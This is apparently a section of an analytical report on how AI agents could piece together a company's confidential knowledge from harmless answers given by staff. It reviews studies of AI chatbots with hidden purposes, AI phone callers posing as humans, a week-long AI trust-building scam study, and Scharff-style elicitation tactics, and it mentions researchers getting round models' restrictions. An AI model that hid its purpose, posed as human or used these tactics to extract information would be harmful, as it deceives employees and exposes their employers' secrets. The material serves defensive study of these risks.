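Across all settings, the agent reached someone who knew the whole secret in only about 30% of runs. Zuin and colleagues compared how often this happened in each setting with how closely the final descriptions matched the original, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.06). This is the paper's most worrying result for a defender, because companies usually protect a secret by watching the few people who know all of it. At the pump company, that would mean warning the four executives to be careful, but the assistant never spoke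 to them.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The agent tended to reach the full holder in companies where few other people knew anything, and good descriptions are also hard to write in those companies. Reaching the full holder might therefore help a lot within each company even if there is no correlation across companies. A fairer test would compare runs in the same setting that did and did not reach the full holder.

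### What the 94.9% leaves out

Despite its name, the 94.9% "full-knowledge recall" figure is weak evidence of how much the agent learned from the staff. A run counted as a success if the final description mentioned every column, even if it explained none of them correctly. According to the paper, the agent had the column names before it spoke to anyone, so it could have passed by copying out its starting list. The 44 failures look like cases where the agent lost track of columns that it had at the start.

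The other measures are more informative and more mixed. METEOR compares the words in two texts, allowing for synonyms and different word endings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's column descriptions averaged 0.17 against the originals. A language model rated them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness and 2.65 out of 5 for coherence. A low METEOR score can simply mean different wording, and the faithfulness score suggests that the agent seldom wrote anything false. But short, accurate notes that leave out half of what matters could get the same three scores. Zuin and colleagues say that the values alone do not establish how good the descriptions were.

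The agent also overrated its work somewhat. It gave its final descriptions an average of 7.43 out of 10 without seeing the true description, and 6.75 when it could compare the two. These two sets of scores were strongly correlated (0.73), but the scores it gave without the true description correlated only weakly with the word overlap (0.26). A spy running such an agent would not have the true description, and so would have only a rough idea of whether a draft was complete.

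The job was easier in the simulation than it would be in a company. The simulated staff had no stated reason to refuse. The table was not confidential, nobody risked a reprimand for describing it, and no one reported the agent for asking. Each missing fact was also something an employee could simply state, whereas the pump company's assistant, or whoever read its notes, had to infer the change of supplier from facts that nobody connected with it. The simulation therefore tested finding and collecting facts, but not drawing conclusions from them.

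The companies with 20 levels of hierarchy were also unrealistic. By the paper's formula for team size, a firm of 200 people with 20 levels would have about 1.3 people reporting to each manager. With no informal ties, such a firm is close to a single long chain, so the agent unsurprisingly needed many contacts there. The average for companies without informal ties includes these cases, so it probably overstates how much a normal company would gain by discouraging informal ties.

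The results for the decay setting are puzzling. Zuin and colleagues describe high decay as an environment where knowledge quickly becomes obsolete, which should keep facts close to the full holder. Under the formula above, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the chance that a fact crosses a tie from 63% to 46% when β₀ is 0.5. Yet the runs with decay at 0.8 had fewer contacts, better scores and less need of the full holder, all of which suggest that facts spread more widely. The program may have multiplied the rate of sharing by the decay value at each step, so that 0.8 preserved more of the rate than 0.5 and the label was reversed. With a starting rate of 0.1, the chance of a fact ever crossing one tie would then be about 40% at 0.8 and 19% at 0.5. This would fit the results, but it is a guess about the code. Until someone checks it, the simulation can't be used as evidence that fast-moving companies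 leak more or less than slow ones.

In Zuin and colleagues' model, an informal tie carries knowledge about the table as well as a reporting line does. They note that in real companies, informal ties are more likely to carry informal knowledge than business knowledge. People who play football together, for example, may talk about football rather than work. If so, adding informal ties would help an agent less than their results suggest. The HP Labs emails can't settle this because they show who wrote to whom but not what they wrote about. Hansen's project teams did get useful knowledge from weak ties to other divisions, but those were working relationships.

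### Search without referrals

An experiment with much newer models suggests how much the referrals in the simulation mattered. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, Hsu and Lu (2026) gave four OpenAI models 18 customer-service tasks, of the kind a retailer's agent might handle, under three arrangements. In the first, the agent could look up and change records itself. In the second, it had to go through one assistant who could do everything. In the third, six simulated participants each held part of the necessary knowledge and powers but did not announce what they could do, so the agent had to find out by asking.

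The average success rate fell from 83% with direct access to 74% with one assistant and 45% with six. With six, success rates ranged from 13% for the weakest model, GPT-5.2, to 65% for the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from one assistant to six was statistically clear for the two weaker models. For the two stronger models it was 11 percentage points, and the study was too small to tell whether this drop was due to chance.

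The participants never told the agent whom to ask instead, so a question to the wrong person did not point it to the right one. The agents asked an average of 5.4 to 7.3 such questions per trial, depending on the model. In 84 of the 118 failed trials with six participants, the agent did not get a fact it needed. It had approached the person who held the fact in 72 of these trials and never approached them in the other 12. Finding the right person was therefore a smaller problem than getting the information from them, at least with only six people to choose from.

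Hsu and Lu caution that they cannot tell whether the agents asked badly or the simulated participants answered badly. They also changed several things at once when they went from one assistant to six, so the missing referrals may explain only part of the drop. And their agents had to get participants to carry out actions, while the agent of Zuin and colleagues only had to learn things. Still, a small model from an earlier generation apparently had little trouble with 200 employees who redirected it, while a much stronger one failed a third of the time with six participants who would not. Some of that gap comes from the lenient measure used for the smaller model, which counted a mention of every column as success. But the gap also fits the common-sense view that colleagues do much of a searcher's work when they say "you should talk to Maria about that".

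If that is right, an employee can help an agent without disclosing anything confidential. The accounts clerk at the pump company might decline to discuss the motor contract but mention that the purchasing manager handles it, so the agent learns whom to ask. The need-to-know rule covers what people say about the secret, and few people would think to apply it to a colleague's name.

### Trials with real staff

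Zuin and colleagues wrote that they were deploying the agent at Kunumi with real employees, and that preliminary results indicated better documentation. They gave no figures, and no fuller account of the trial seems to have appeared since. The evidence that an agent can follow referrals through a real company to undocumented knowledge therefore comes from simulated staff and from research on human searchers.

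*From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, by Roudiere and Lento, describes a trial of the interviewing half of the method on real people at LR Technologies, a consulting firm in Toulouse. The firm's consultants must write a report on their client work every three months, but only a quarter of the 1,200 reports due in a year had arrived, and a third of those needed more information. In the trial system, one language model asks the questions, another drafts the report, and a third checks the draft against the requirements and advises the first on what to ask next. This is close to the loop in the simulation, except that the agent interviews only one person and doesn't have to find out who has the information.

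Twelve employees used the agent. A session took 94 minutes on average, compared with four to five hours for writing a report by hand, and the agent asked roughly 30 questions. A language model gave the resulting reports an average score of 6.84 out of 10, compared with 6.47 for the older reports that a senior employee had judged high quality. The consultants found the questions relevant but sometimes repetitive, and they had to proofread because the agent occasionally made things up. The system ran entirely on the firm's own computer with two high-end graphics cards, so no outside AI company could have seen what it asked.

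The consultants knew what the interview was for, could read the draft as it grew, and were describing their own projects to their own employer, so the trial did not test whether people would disclose restricted knowledge. It does suggest that real employees have limited patience, unlike the simulated ones. In the section on their tasks, seven of the twelve consultants locked the text to force the agent to move on. That section also received the lowest rating, 5.4 out of 10. Thirty questions are a lot for someone who did not ask to be interviewed. An agent that visits the same people repeatedly, as the simulated one sometimes did, would probably annoy some of them, and they might mention it to a manager.

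### Guessing who knows what from message logs

The simulated agent picked its first contact at random. An agent that could read the company's messages might start closer to the people who know. Similar software predates language models. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes expert-finding systems that build a directory of who knows what from email records and document authorship. Earlier directories relied on staff to update them, and staff stopped when they got busy. Automatic directories avoid that problem, but they only identify who is likely to know, so the agent would still need a conversation to get the knowledge.

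Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, tested how well language models can identify who knows what. They used 27,188 Slack messages that 43 people at one company posted between 2017 and 2024. Seven models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI read the messages, listed skills and technical terms for each person, and estimated how well the person knew each one. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the listed terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the estimates.

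The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and half of its estimates were within 15 points. The OpenAI models were off by about 33. The models had trouble judging people who had written very few messages, but beyond a low threshold, more messages did not improve the estimates. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages are greetings, acknowledgements and arrangements that reveal little, and that people know many things they never mention in chat.

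An average error of 21 points is too large to tell which of two engineers knows more about motors. It may be good enough for an agent that needs a shortlist, since a wrong first guess takes up one conversation and may lead to a referral. Even that is uncertain. The paper does not report the error from giving everyone the same middling score, so it is hard to judge how much the models learned from the messages. People rated only the terms the models had listed, so knowledge the models missed did not count as an error. Self-ratings are also an imperfect measure, since some people are more modest than others.

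The test also covered skills, such as a programming language, and not whether someone has heard a particular piece of news. Message logs may be better for finding out who has heard the news. Searching the pump company's logs for "pallet" would lead straight to the warehouse planner, without any estimate of expertise. Logs can also contain the secret itself, and then the agent doesn't need to talk to anyone.

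All this depends on access that many operators do not have. Watanabe and Ishimaru worked from an export of the company's chat archive, with an ethics review and the consent of the people they assessed. They treated the logs as highly sensitive and replaced names with codes. They still had to send parts of the archive to outside AI companies, which many organisations would forbid, so they propose using models that run on the organisation's own computers. That would keep the messages away from outside firms, but an insider with the right permissions could still consult the profile of who knows what. An outsider posing as a recruiter has no chat archive and must rely on public profiles and referrals. An official assistant may well have access to the company's shared channels, and a vendor or intruder who controls the assistant would have the same access.

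Differences in vocabulary also hinder an agent. Sundaresan notes that teams which work apart develop their own names for the same thing, so a search using one team's terms fails in another team's records. If purchasing calls the supplier change by a project name and the test laboratory calls it "the new samples", a simple word search for either name would miss what the other team wrote. Language models can recognise that two descriptions probably refer to the same thing, and Sundaresan uses one to do this.

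Hivemind, the system Sundaresan proposes, would also remove the conversation with the colleague. Each employee's AI assistant keeps a record of the decisions and reasoning from their work together. When someone needs help, their assistant queries colleagues' assistants, which answer from these records within limits that each person sets and can refer the question onwards. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not measured whether it benefits a company. His concern is lost knowledge, and he keeps the records with individuals partly because he suspects that people share less when a central system can see everything they contribute. But in a company that worked this way, an agent seeking a secret could follow referrals from one assistant to the next at any hour. The engineer whose notes mentioned the sample motors would never see the question, so they would have no chance to hesitate before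 it was answered.

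## Why people disclose in conversation

The agents that Hsu and Lu tested usually approached the participant who held a missing fact, but then failed to get it. The pump company's five employees answered at once, because the questions sounded like part of somebody's job and answering was easier than deciding whether they should.

Psychologists have long tested how police and intelligence interviewers can get information from people who would rather withhold some of it. More recently, computer scientists have run experiments in which a chatbot or an automated caller asks the questions. The volunteers in these experiments disclosed their own personal details or secrets invented for the experiment, never a real employer's secrets, which limits what a company can conclude from the results.

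### Friendly questions from a human

Hanns Scharff interrogated prisoners of war for the German air force during the Second World War. He was friendly and conversational, and prisoners told him what he wanted to know without realising it. Psychologists have since turned his approach into a set of tactics called the Scharff technique.

*Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) explains how the technique is meant to work. Many people who talk to an intelligence service share only some of what they know. They try to guess what the interviewer is after so they can avoid revealing it, and they see no point in hiding what the interviewer already knows. The interviewer therefore appears to know most of the story, asks very few questions, shows no special interest in new information, and occasionally makes a claim for the other person to confirm or deny. That person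 gets few clues about what matters and may feel that one more detail makes no difference.

In the usual experiment, participants play an informant who knows something about a terrorist group's planned attack. The informant sympathises with the group but needs help from the police, so the researchers tell participants to reveal neither too much nor too little. Some talk to an interviewer who uses the technique, and others to one who asks ordinary open and specific questions. The researchers count the new facts each participant reveals and ask participants how much they think they revealed.

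May (2017), in *Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects*, reports an experiment on the Scharff technique with 93 participants. People interviewed with the technique revealed more new information than those asked direct questions, thought the interviewer knew more, and found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted. They also underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it.

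Employees' underestimate of how much they disclosed may matter more to a company than the extra facts. Employees who think they said little have no reason to mention the conversation. If the security team later asks what they disclosed, they may unintentionally leave things out.

People also like to correct mistakes, so an interviewer might say something wrong and wait for the right answer. *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (2014), which appears to cover the same experiment, suggests that this approach is riskier for the interviewer, because claims that invited a correction revealed more about the interviewer's aims than claims that invited a simple yes. An agent that has already spoken to several colleagues may be able to guess correctly and would then only need someone to agree.

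May and Granhag also studied how an interviewer comes to seem well informed, in two experiments with 60 people each. Participants phoned an interviewer who described part of what the police knew and then ended the call. Some interviewers first said that they already had most of the important information, while others started without saying this. Participants thought the interviewers who didn't say this knew more, and looked less actively for gaps in their knowledge. The experiments measured only impressions, not disclosure, because the call ended before participants could reveal anything. The pump company's assistant would not need to create an impression of knowledge from a few facts, as a human interviewer does, because by its fifth conversation it would know a good deal about the company.

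The evidence on how much extra information the Scharff technique produces is mixed. May and Granhag wrote that it had outperformed direct questioning on every important measure. Luke (2020) pooled the experiments in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique of Hanns Joachim Scharff* and also concluded that the technique draws out more new information and leads people to underestimate what they have said, although many questions remain open. But in an experiment with 180 people working in groups of three, the technique and direct questions produced the same amount of new information. The technique still led people to underestimate their own contribution, and they overestimated what the rest of their group had revealed. This could matter in a company, since someone who believes that colleagues have already talked has less reason to hold back.

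A weakness of all these experiments is that the researchers told participants to reveal something. The secrets were invented, and many participants were students (42 of the 60 in one of May and Granhag's experiments were studying psychology). The results show how an interviewer can change how much a half-willing person reveals, but not how many people would talk in the first place.

The role of trickery is also easy to exaggerate. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* proposes a model in which people decide what to disclose to get an outcome they prefer. On this view, the pump company's quality engineer chose to mention the full test bench because doing so would make the write-up accurate and keep the conversation short. The engineer misjudged only how useful that fact was to someone who had the other four.

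### Chatbots with a hidden purpose

A chatbot can hide its purpose while being open about being an AI. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of such chatbots with 502 people. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and at first told them only that the study was about their experience of chatting with an AI.

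Each participant talked to one of twelve chatbots, which combined four strategies with three freely available language models. The benign chatbots just chatted. The direct ones kept asking for personal information. The benefit-first ones dealt with the user's request before asking. The sympathetic ones did the same and also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. Software then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation, and participants rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how risky it seemed.

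All three strategies for collecting data got more than the benign chatbot, which got almost nothing. The direct and benefit-first chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them, although the paper's abstract calls the social strategies the most effective. The sympathetic chatbot collected less, but people trusted it as much as the benign one and rarely lied to it.

| Chatbot | Personal data collected | Trust | Share of the 40 confirmed cases of false data |
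|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Almost none | High | 3 |
| Direct | Most | Lower than benign and sympathetic | 16 |
| Benefit-first | Most | Lower than benign | 17 |
| Sympathetic | In between | About the same as benign | 4 |

The last column comes from a check on 70 people who admitted giving false information. Zhan and colleagues could compare the answers of 41 of them with Prolific's existing data, and 40 had given false details. The benign chatbot's low number means little because it seldom asked for anything. The sympathetic chatbot's low number is more informative because it asked about as often as the direct and benefit-first ones. For someone drawing a conclusion from many answers, a smaller set of true ones is probably more useful than a larger set that includes lies.

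Participants' comments help explain the difference. They objected to questions as too personal or sensitive in 34% of conversations with direct chatbots and 19% of those with benefit-first ones. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Another, who had asked for advice about changing jobs, was annoyed that the chatbot asked for a name and age instead of asking about skills. Nobody reported discomfort with the sympathetic chatbots, whose questions followed more naturally from the conversation, though a few people found the chatbots' stories fake.

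The sympathetic chatbot is also the closest these experiments come to testing reciprocity, the habit of answering one confidence with another. But it combined stories with empathy, approval and a promise of secrecy, so it is unclear from the trial which of these worked. The comments suggest that staying on topic mattered at least as much. A documentation assistant's questions seem on topic from the start, because a warehouse planner, for example, expects it to ask about racking.

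Zhan and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a form that invited 50 new participants to enter personal details before a chat, in return for a more personal service. Only 12 people (24%) entered anything, and the three who completed every field gave false information. By contrast, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the benefit-first chatbot on the largest model, and 40 of 43 did so to the sympathetic chatbot on the same model. People answered 84% of the benefit-first chatbot's personal questions and 88% of the sympathetic chatbot's. Zhan and colleagues report that over 90% of people disclosed data to the malicious chatbots, but this figure comes from these two, which were the most successful of the nine.

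Part of the gap is due to how the researchers counted. Mentioning a hobby in a chat counted as disclosure, whereas entering one on the form took a deliberate decision to hand over data. People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income. Still, the same difference between chatting and filling in a form would exist in a company. If the pump company had sent its staff a form asking about upcoming changes to suppliers, many would probably have stopped to think about who wanted to know.

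The amount of data collected also depended somewhat on the language model. Llama 3 70B, the largest of the three, collected the most, partly because it tended to ask several personal questions at once. People said that it asked for too much data, but they did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. The least was collected by a Mistral model, which often stopped following its instructions after two or three exchanges and just answered the user's questions.

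### A caller with a false identity

Everyone in Zhan and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to an AI. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), later retitled *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested an AI that pretended to be human in vishing (phone phishing) calls. Their system connected OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, and it held phone conversations without human help.

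The 240 participants, also from Prolific, played the secretary of an invented company. Each had a set of facts about the company, some public and some sensitive, and took three calls. Two callers asked only for public information. The other, which could come first, second or third, posed as a business partner or a colleague and tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's username and password, or the secretary's social security number. The researchers did not tell participants that the callers were automated.

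Figueiredo and colleagues ran the experiment four times, each time with 60 new people and a stronger warning. In total, 124 people (52%) gave the caller the sensitive information, but the rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told them beforehand. Figueiredo and colleagues report the first and last of the figures below, and the middle two can be calculated from their breakdown of the failed calls.

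| Instructions to the secretary | People who disclosed (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Behave professionally | 46 (77%) |
| Also, do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| Also, examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) |
| A new video stressing caution, which said that the company had already suffered attacks by phone | 20 (33%) |

Warnings clearly helped, although the last drop, from 23 people to 20, could be chance. The examples in the third set of instructions included direct phone numbers, social security numbers and passwords, which were what the callers wanted, yet more than a third of people still gave them away. An employer worried about aggregation is in a worse position, since no list of examples would include pallet sizes or part numbers.

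The high disclosure rate among people told only to be professional shows how strong the wish to be helpful can be. Answering callers' questions is a secretary's job. When asked why they had or had not shared information, 35% of all participants said they had felt somewhat obliged or interested. One person who had given out the chief executive's number in the experiment wrote that their real employer never does so, and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing." The researchers found no significant link between disclosure and gender, age, education or profession.

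Of the 116 people who did not disclose, 61 refused outright, three gave wrong information and four calls failed for technical reasons. The remaining 48 said they were not authorised to answer and suggested that the caller speak to a colleague or send an email. Figueiredo and colleagues count these calls as failures because the caller hung up without the information. Such a call would be partial progress for an agent that searches by referral. The deferral protects the company only if the next person is more careful, or if someone calls back on a number they already trust.

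Longer calls succeeded less often. Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average, and the figures imply that unsuccessful ones lasted about 127. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of success roughly halve with every additional 30 seconds. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that longer calls give people more chances to notice something wrong. This may be true, but unsuccessful calls could also last longer because the caller has to argue, whereas a call ends quickly when the secretary reads out the number. So the finding doesn't show that an agent would do worse by getting to know people slowly.

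The false identity was not very convincing. After the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some may have realised it only in hindsight, but the callers paused for about two seconds before replying and sometimes interrupted people, so many participants probably did suspect something at the time. If so, a good number of them gave a password or phone number to a caller they thought was a machine. People who found the caller credible were more likely to disclose, but some who did not find it credible also disclosed.

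The calls cost about 39 cents each. Allowing for failures, Figueiredo and colleagues estimate that a successful call would cost an attacker between 50 cents and $1.16, depending on how well warned the staff were. At these prices, a company cannot count on attackers giving up, even if most calls fail.

### Trust built over a week

A phone call leaves little time for a relationship to form. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied relationships that lasted a week. They wanted to know whether an AI could do the trust-building part of a romance scam, in which criminals spend weeks winning a person's trust before asking for money.

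The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and told them they would chat on WhatsApp with two people for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was human, but the other was an agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and claimed to be human. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. The agent delayed its replies, made small typing errors, remembered earlier chats and sometimes restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

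Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished it. They trusted the AI partner significantly more than the human one (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app the AI suggested, while 18% installed the one the human suggested. Participants reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it, but the difference in how reliable they found the two partners was not statistically significant. They sent most of their messages to the AI. One described it as "a very good listener, interested in everything I had to say".

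Of the 22 participants, about ten complied with the AI (46%) and about four with the human (18%). With so few participants, the true rates for people like these could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 65% for the AI and from 7% to 39% for the human, and these ranges overlap. The six-person difference would pass the usual test of statistical significance only if everyone who complied with the human had also complied with the AI. The result for trust is firmer because it uses a graded score from every participant.

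There are other reasons for caution. The human partners suggested a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may have found one more useful than the other. The human partners had six hours of training and did the work as part of their university jobs, while real scammers have months of practice. The study also required participants to keep talking, so it cannot show whether they would have chosen to. The study's best evidence is probably that the agent kept up a false identity for seven days. It once forgot a participant's name and reintroduced itself by mistake, and people accepted an ordinary excuse. When the researchers later revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it, but few had stayed suspicious during the week.

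An operator seeking company knowledge might want this kind of relationship with a few well-placed people, although most of the pump company's five employees disclosed information without one. A week's trust is useful later because a person who has come to like a colleague is less likely to ask why that colleague wants to know about a contract.

### Do people open up more to an AI?

Human interviewers make some people nervous, so these people might disclose more to an AI that doesn't judge them. Some recent evidence supports this. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice chatbot interviewed 15 students about how they use AI, and a human researcher then asked them about the experience. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them. One participant whose first language was not English liked that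 the chatbot never seemed confused.

But some students also made less effort. One said that they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into their answers. The chatbot asked for an example or more detail in only 5% of its turns. It was instructed to ask one question at a time, but it asked more than a quarter of its questions in groups, and students often answered only the first in a group.

The study is weak evidence that people disclose more to an AI, because it had no comparison group that talked to a human about the same topic, and the topic was hardly sensitive. Shallow answers would be of little use to an operator who wants know-how, but a short, careless answer from a relaxed employee is enough for the pump company's assistant.

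Several students also brought up job interviews without being asked, and some thought that a company that has a machine conduct an interview does not care much about the person. Staff who feel this way about a documentation assistant may answer it curtly. They could also be less careful about what they tell it if they assume that no human will read the notes.

### Can people tell a synthetic voice?

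Delays and interruptions revealed the automated callers in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment more than their words did. Voice alone is now a poor way to tell whether a caller is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short clips of scam calls and asked them whether each speaker was human or AI. Half of the clips were synthetic, and the rest were recordings of people reading the same scripts.

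Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human, and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotional tone, and were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The researchers had written the same "ums" and pauses into both versions, so these clues could not help. This makes the test harder than some real calls, but an operator could also add them to an AI voice.

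The study is too limited to show that people are reliably worse than chance at telling synthetic voices from human ones. It used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, and an unusually stiff human reader would be enough to lower the score. The clips also lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and listeners couldn't respond, whereas in a real conversation they can notice slow replies or ask an unexpected question. Still, the study suggests that a human-sounding voice is a bad reason to trust a caller.

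### From volunteers to employees

None of the experiments tested an employee who knew something confidential about a real employer. Role-play probably makes people more willing to disclose an outright secret, since they don't risk their jobs by giving away a made-up password. Payment may also make them more willing, because volunteers on Prolific want to finish the task and keep a good rating. Participants in Figueiredo and colleagues' calls had also agreed in advance to studies that involve deception, and 801 of the 1,099 people who signed up never finished.

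Participants in Zhan and colleagues' study gave away real information about themselves. People can share their age or hobbies without breaking a promise to anyone, and they can lie, as many participants did when a chatbot's questions became too intrusive. Evasion protected some participants, but it may be harder at work, at least with an official tool. Giving false information to the company's own documentation assistant would be a fault in itself, and refusing to answer might look unhelpful to a manager.

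The AI systems in these experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models hold better conversations. The long pauses that gave away the automated callers are a fixable engineering problem. But in all three main experiments, the researchers got round the models' built-in restrictions on collecting such information or pretending to be human. An operator who wants passwords would have to do the same, though probably not one who asks only about routine matters such as pallets.

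*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how employees respond to an attacker who knows their company. The study asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs and used a language model to write each of them up to eight phishing emails. The emails drew on four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace to a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and said what they would do with it.

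Each additional level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds of someone saying they would click the link by 28%. Over all three steps, the odds double, but the emails become only about seven points more convincing. Details that fitted a person's job made a message more believable, while wrong or vague ones made it suspicious. Francia and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not what they did, and clicking a link is different from answering a question. Still, the result supports the loop described in CISA's advice, where an attacker uses one person's answer to seem credible to the next. Because wrong details raise suspicion, an agent that has misunderstood an earlier answer may expose itself by repeating it.

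The biggest difference between the experiments and the pump company case is that participants in the experiments were mostly asked for things they had a reason to protect, while the warehouse planner had no such reason. People's resistance to giving up a password is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to a question about racking. The closest comparison is the two ordinary calls that each participant in Figueiredo and colleagues' study received, in which the caller asked for public facts such as the company's address, opening hours or annual revenue. Many participants gave these readily, but in the later rounds, after stronger warnings, some refused to share even public financial information or sent the caller to a colleague. Teaching staff to be this wary of harmless questions might stop some elicitation, but it would also make it harder for couriers, customers and new colleagues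 to get an answer.

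## How harmless fragments add up to a secret

Staff find it hard to be wary of a question about pallets because the answer is harmless until someone combines it with the other four. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of leak by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single source supports it, and some combination of two or more sources does. Sources support a conclusion if they would lead a reviewer to believe it with high confidence, even without proving it. The pump company's change of supplier meets all three conditions.

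### Older names for the problem

Intelligence agencies have long known this problem as the *mosaic theory*. Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that information that seems insignificant may become significant in combination. Jaffer considers this uncontroversial as a fact, but notes that people usually invoke it in legal disputes over secrecy. Just Security, a US law and policy forum, reports that the government has used the theory to classify documents and, increasingly since 2001, to refuse freedom-of-information requests. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* quotes a 2010 decision in which an appeals court, borrowing from the Supreme Court, wrote that a detail that looks trivial may be "of great moment to one who has a broad view of the scene". However, almost anything could be part of some mosaic, and Davis, a researcher on government secrecy, told Defense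 Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding too much.

Financial analysts use the same name for a legitimate research method, in which they combine public information with private details that are individually too minor to affect a share price, then trade on the conclusion. Insider-trading rules generally restrict trading on significant private details but allow analysts to combine minor ones.

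US officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That association must itself meet the standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. NASA's regulation *§ 1203.302* restates both conditions.

This protects the government's own compilation, but not the items in it. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published as an article in 1992, points out that an adversary who can obtain the items can compile them too. It favors the *keystone principle*, under which at least one key piece of classified information must stay classified so that nobody can assemble the whole from unclassified parts. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission applied similar reasoning to shipping records. One record might reveal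 very little, but enough of them would reveal a total, so the commission wanted enough records classified to prevent this. It isn't always clear how many items together should be classified. In the chapter's hypothetical example, the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified, which leaves the status of 23 silos, or 499, undecided.

At the pump company, the travel coordinator's answer is a keystone for the new supplier's identity, because no other answer points to the town with the motor factory. The change of supplier has no keystone, because the sample motors, the expiring contract and the missing part number all suggest it. To hide the change, the company would have to restrict three facts that people use in their daily work. Restricting information is easy when a secret depends on one revealing fact and hard when several facts suggest it.

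The chapter makes an exception for compilations to which someone has added expert judgement, for instance by choosing which items matter. Under trade-secret law, a unique combination of publicly known parts can likewise be a secret if it gives a competitive advantage. In 1992 a specialist had to spend time on that judgement, but a language model can now supply some of it while it collects the items.

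Databases have a numerical version of this problem. Suppose a payroll system gives totals but never shows an individual salary. Someone can ask for a department's total pay, then for the total without its manager, and subtract to get the manager's salary. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) gives the general reason: queries that depend on only a few records make those records easy to deduce. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes *inference*, where someone can deduce an unseen fact from a single response, from *composition*, where it takes two or more.

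The most rigorous response is *differential privacy*, which usually adds random noise to answers so that no single record affects them much. A system M has this property if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of answers A,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A]

A smaller ε means stronger protection. If k answers each have a loss of ε, their total loss is at most kε. The database's owner can therefore set a limit on the total loss and stop answering questions once it is reached.

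This guarantee does not transfer to conversation. A warehouse planner who added random noise to a pallet size would be giving a wrong answer. Differential privacy also hides one record among many, whereas the supplier change affects what many people know. A running total is more useful, but somebody would have to audit questions across conversations to keep one. Even for AI agents that query databases, Lahjouji and Colaco regard accounting for a whole session as an open problem.

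### How many conversations it takes

Suppose that a secret consists of m facts, that a share q of the staff knows each fact, and that an agent talks to n people chosen at random. The chance that none of them knows a particular fact is (1 − q)^n, so the agent finds that fact with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding all m facts is

(1 − (1 − q)^n)^m

For a secret of 20 facts, this gives:

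| Share of staff who know each fact | Conversations | Chance of finding all 20 | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 49% | 19.3 |
| 20% | 30 | 98% | 20.0 |
| 5% | 30 | 0.8% | 15.7 |
| 5% | 65 | 48% | 19.3 |
| 5% | 130 | 97% | 20.0 |

If only 5% of staff know each fact, instead of 20%, the agent needs about four times as many conversations. That would stop most human spies, but the agent could hold 130 conversations in a week.

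The average number of facts found matters more than the chance of finding them all, because few secrets require every fact. With a share of 5% and 30 conversations, the agent almost never finds all 20 facts but finds nearly 16 on average. For a secret made of five facts, like the pump company's, it would find all five 30% of the time and at least four 71% of the time.

The formula assumes that knowing one fact doesn't make someone more likely to know another, that each conversation is with a randomly chosen employee, and that everyone who knows a fact mentions it. None of this is quite true in a company. If the same 5% of staff know all 20 facts, one conversation with any of them could be enough. The chance of meeting one of them in 30 conversations is 79%, compared with the formula's 0.8% chance of collecting all 20 facts. But those people are also the most likely to realise that the information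 is sensitive. Clustering can also slow an agent down, because if it talks only to its first contact's close colleagues, it may keep hearing the same few facts.

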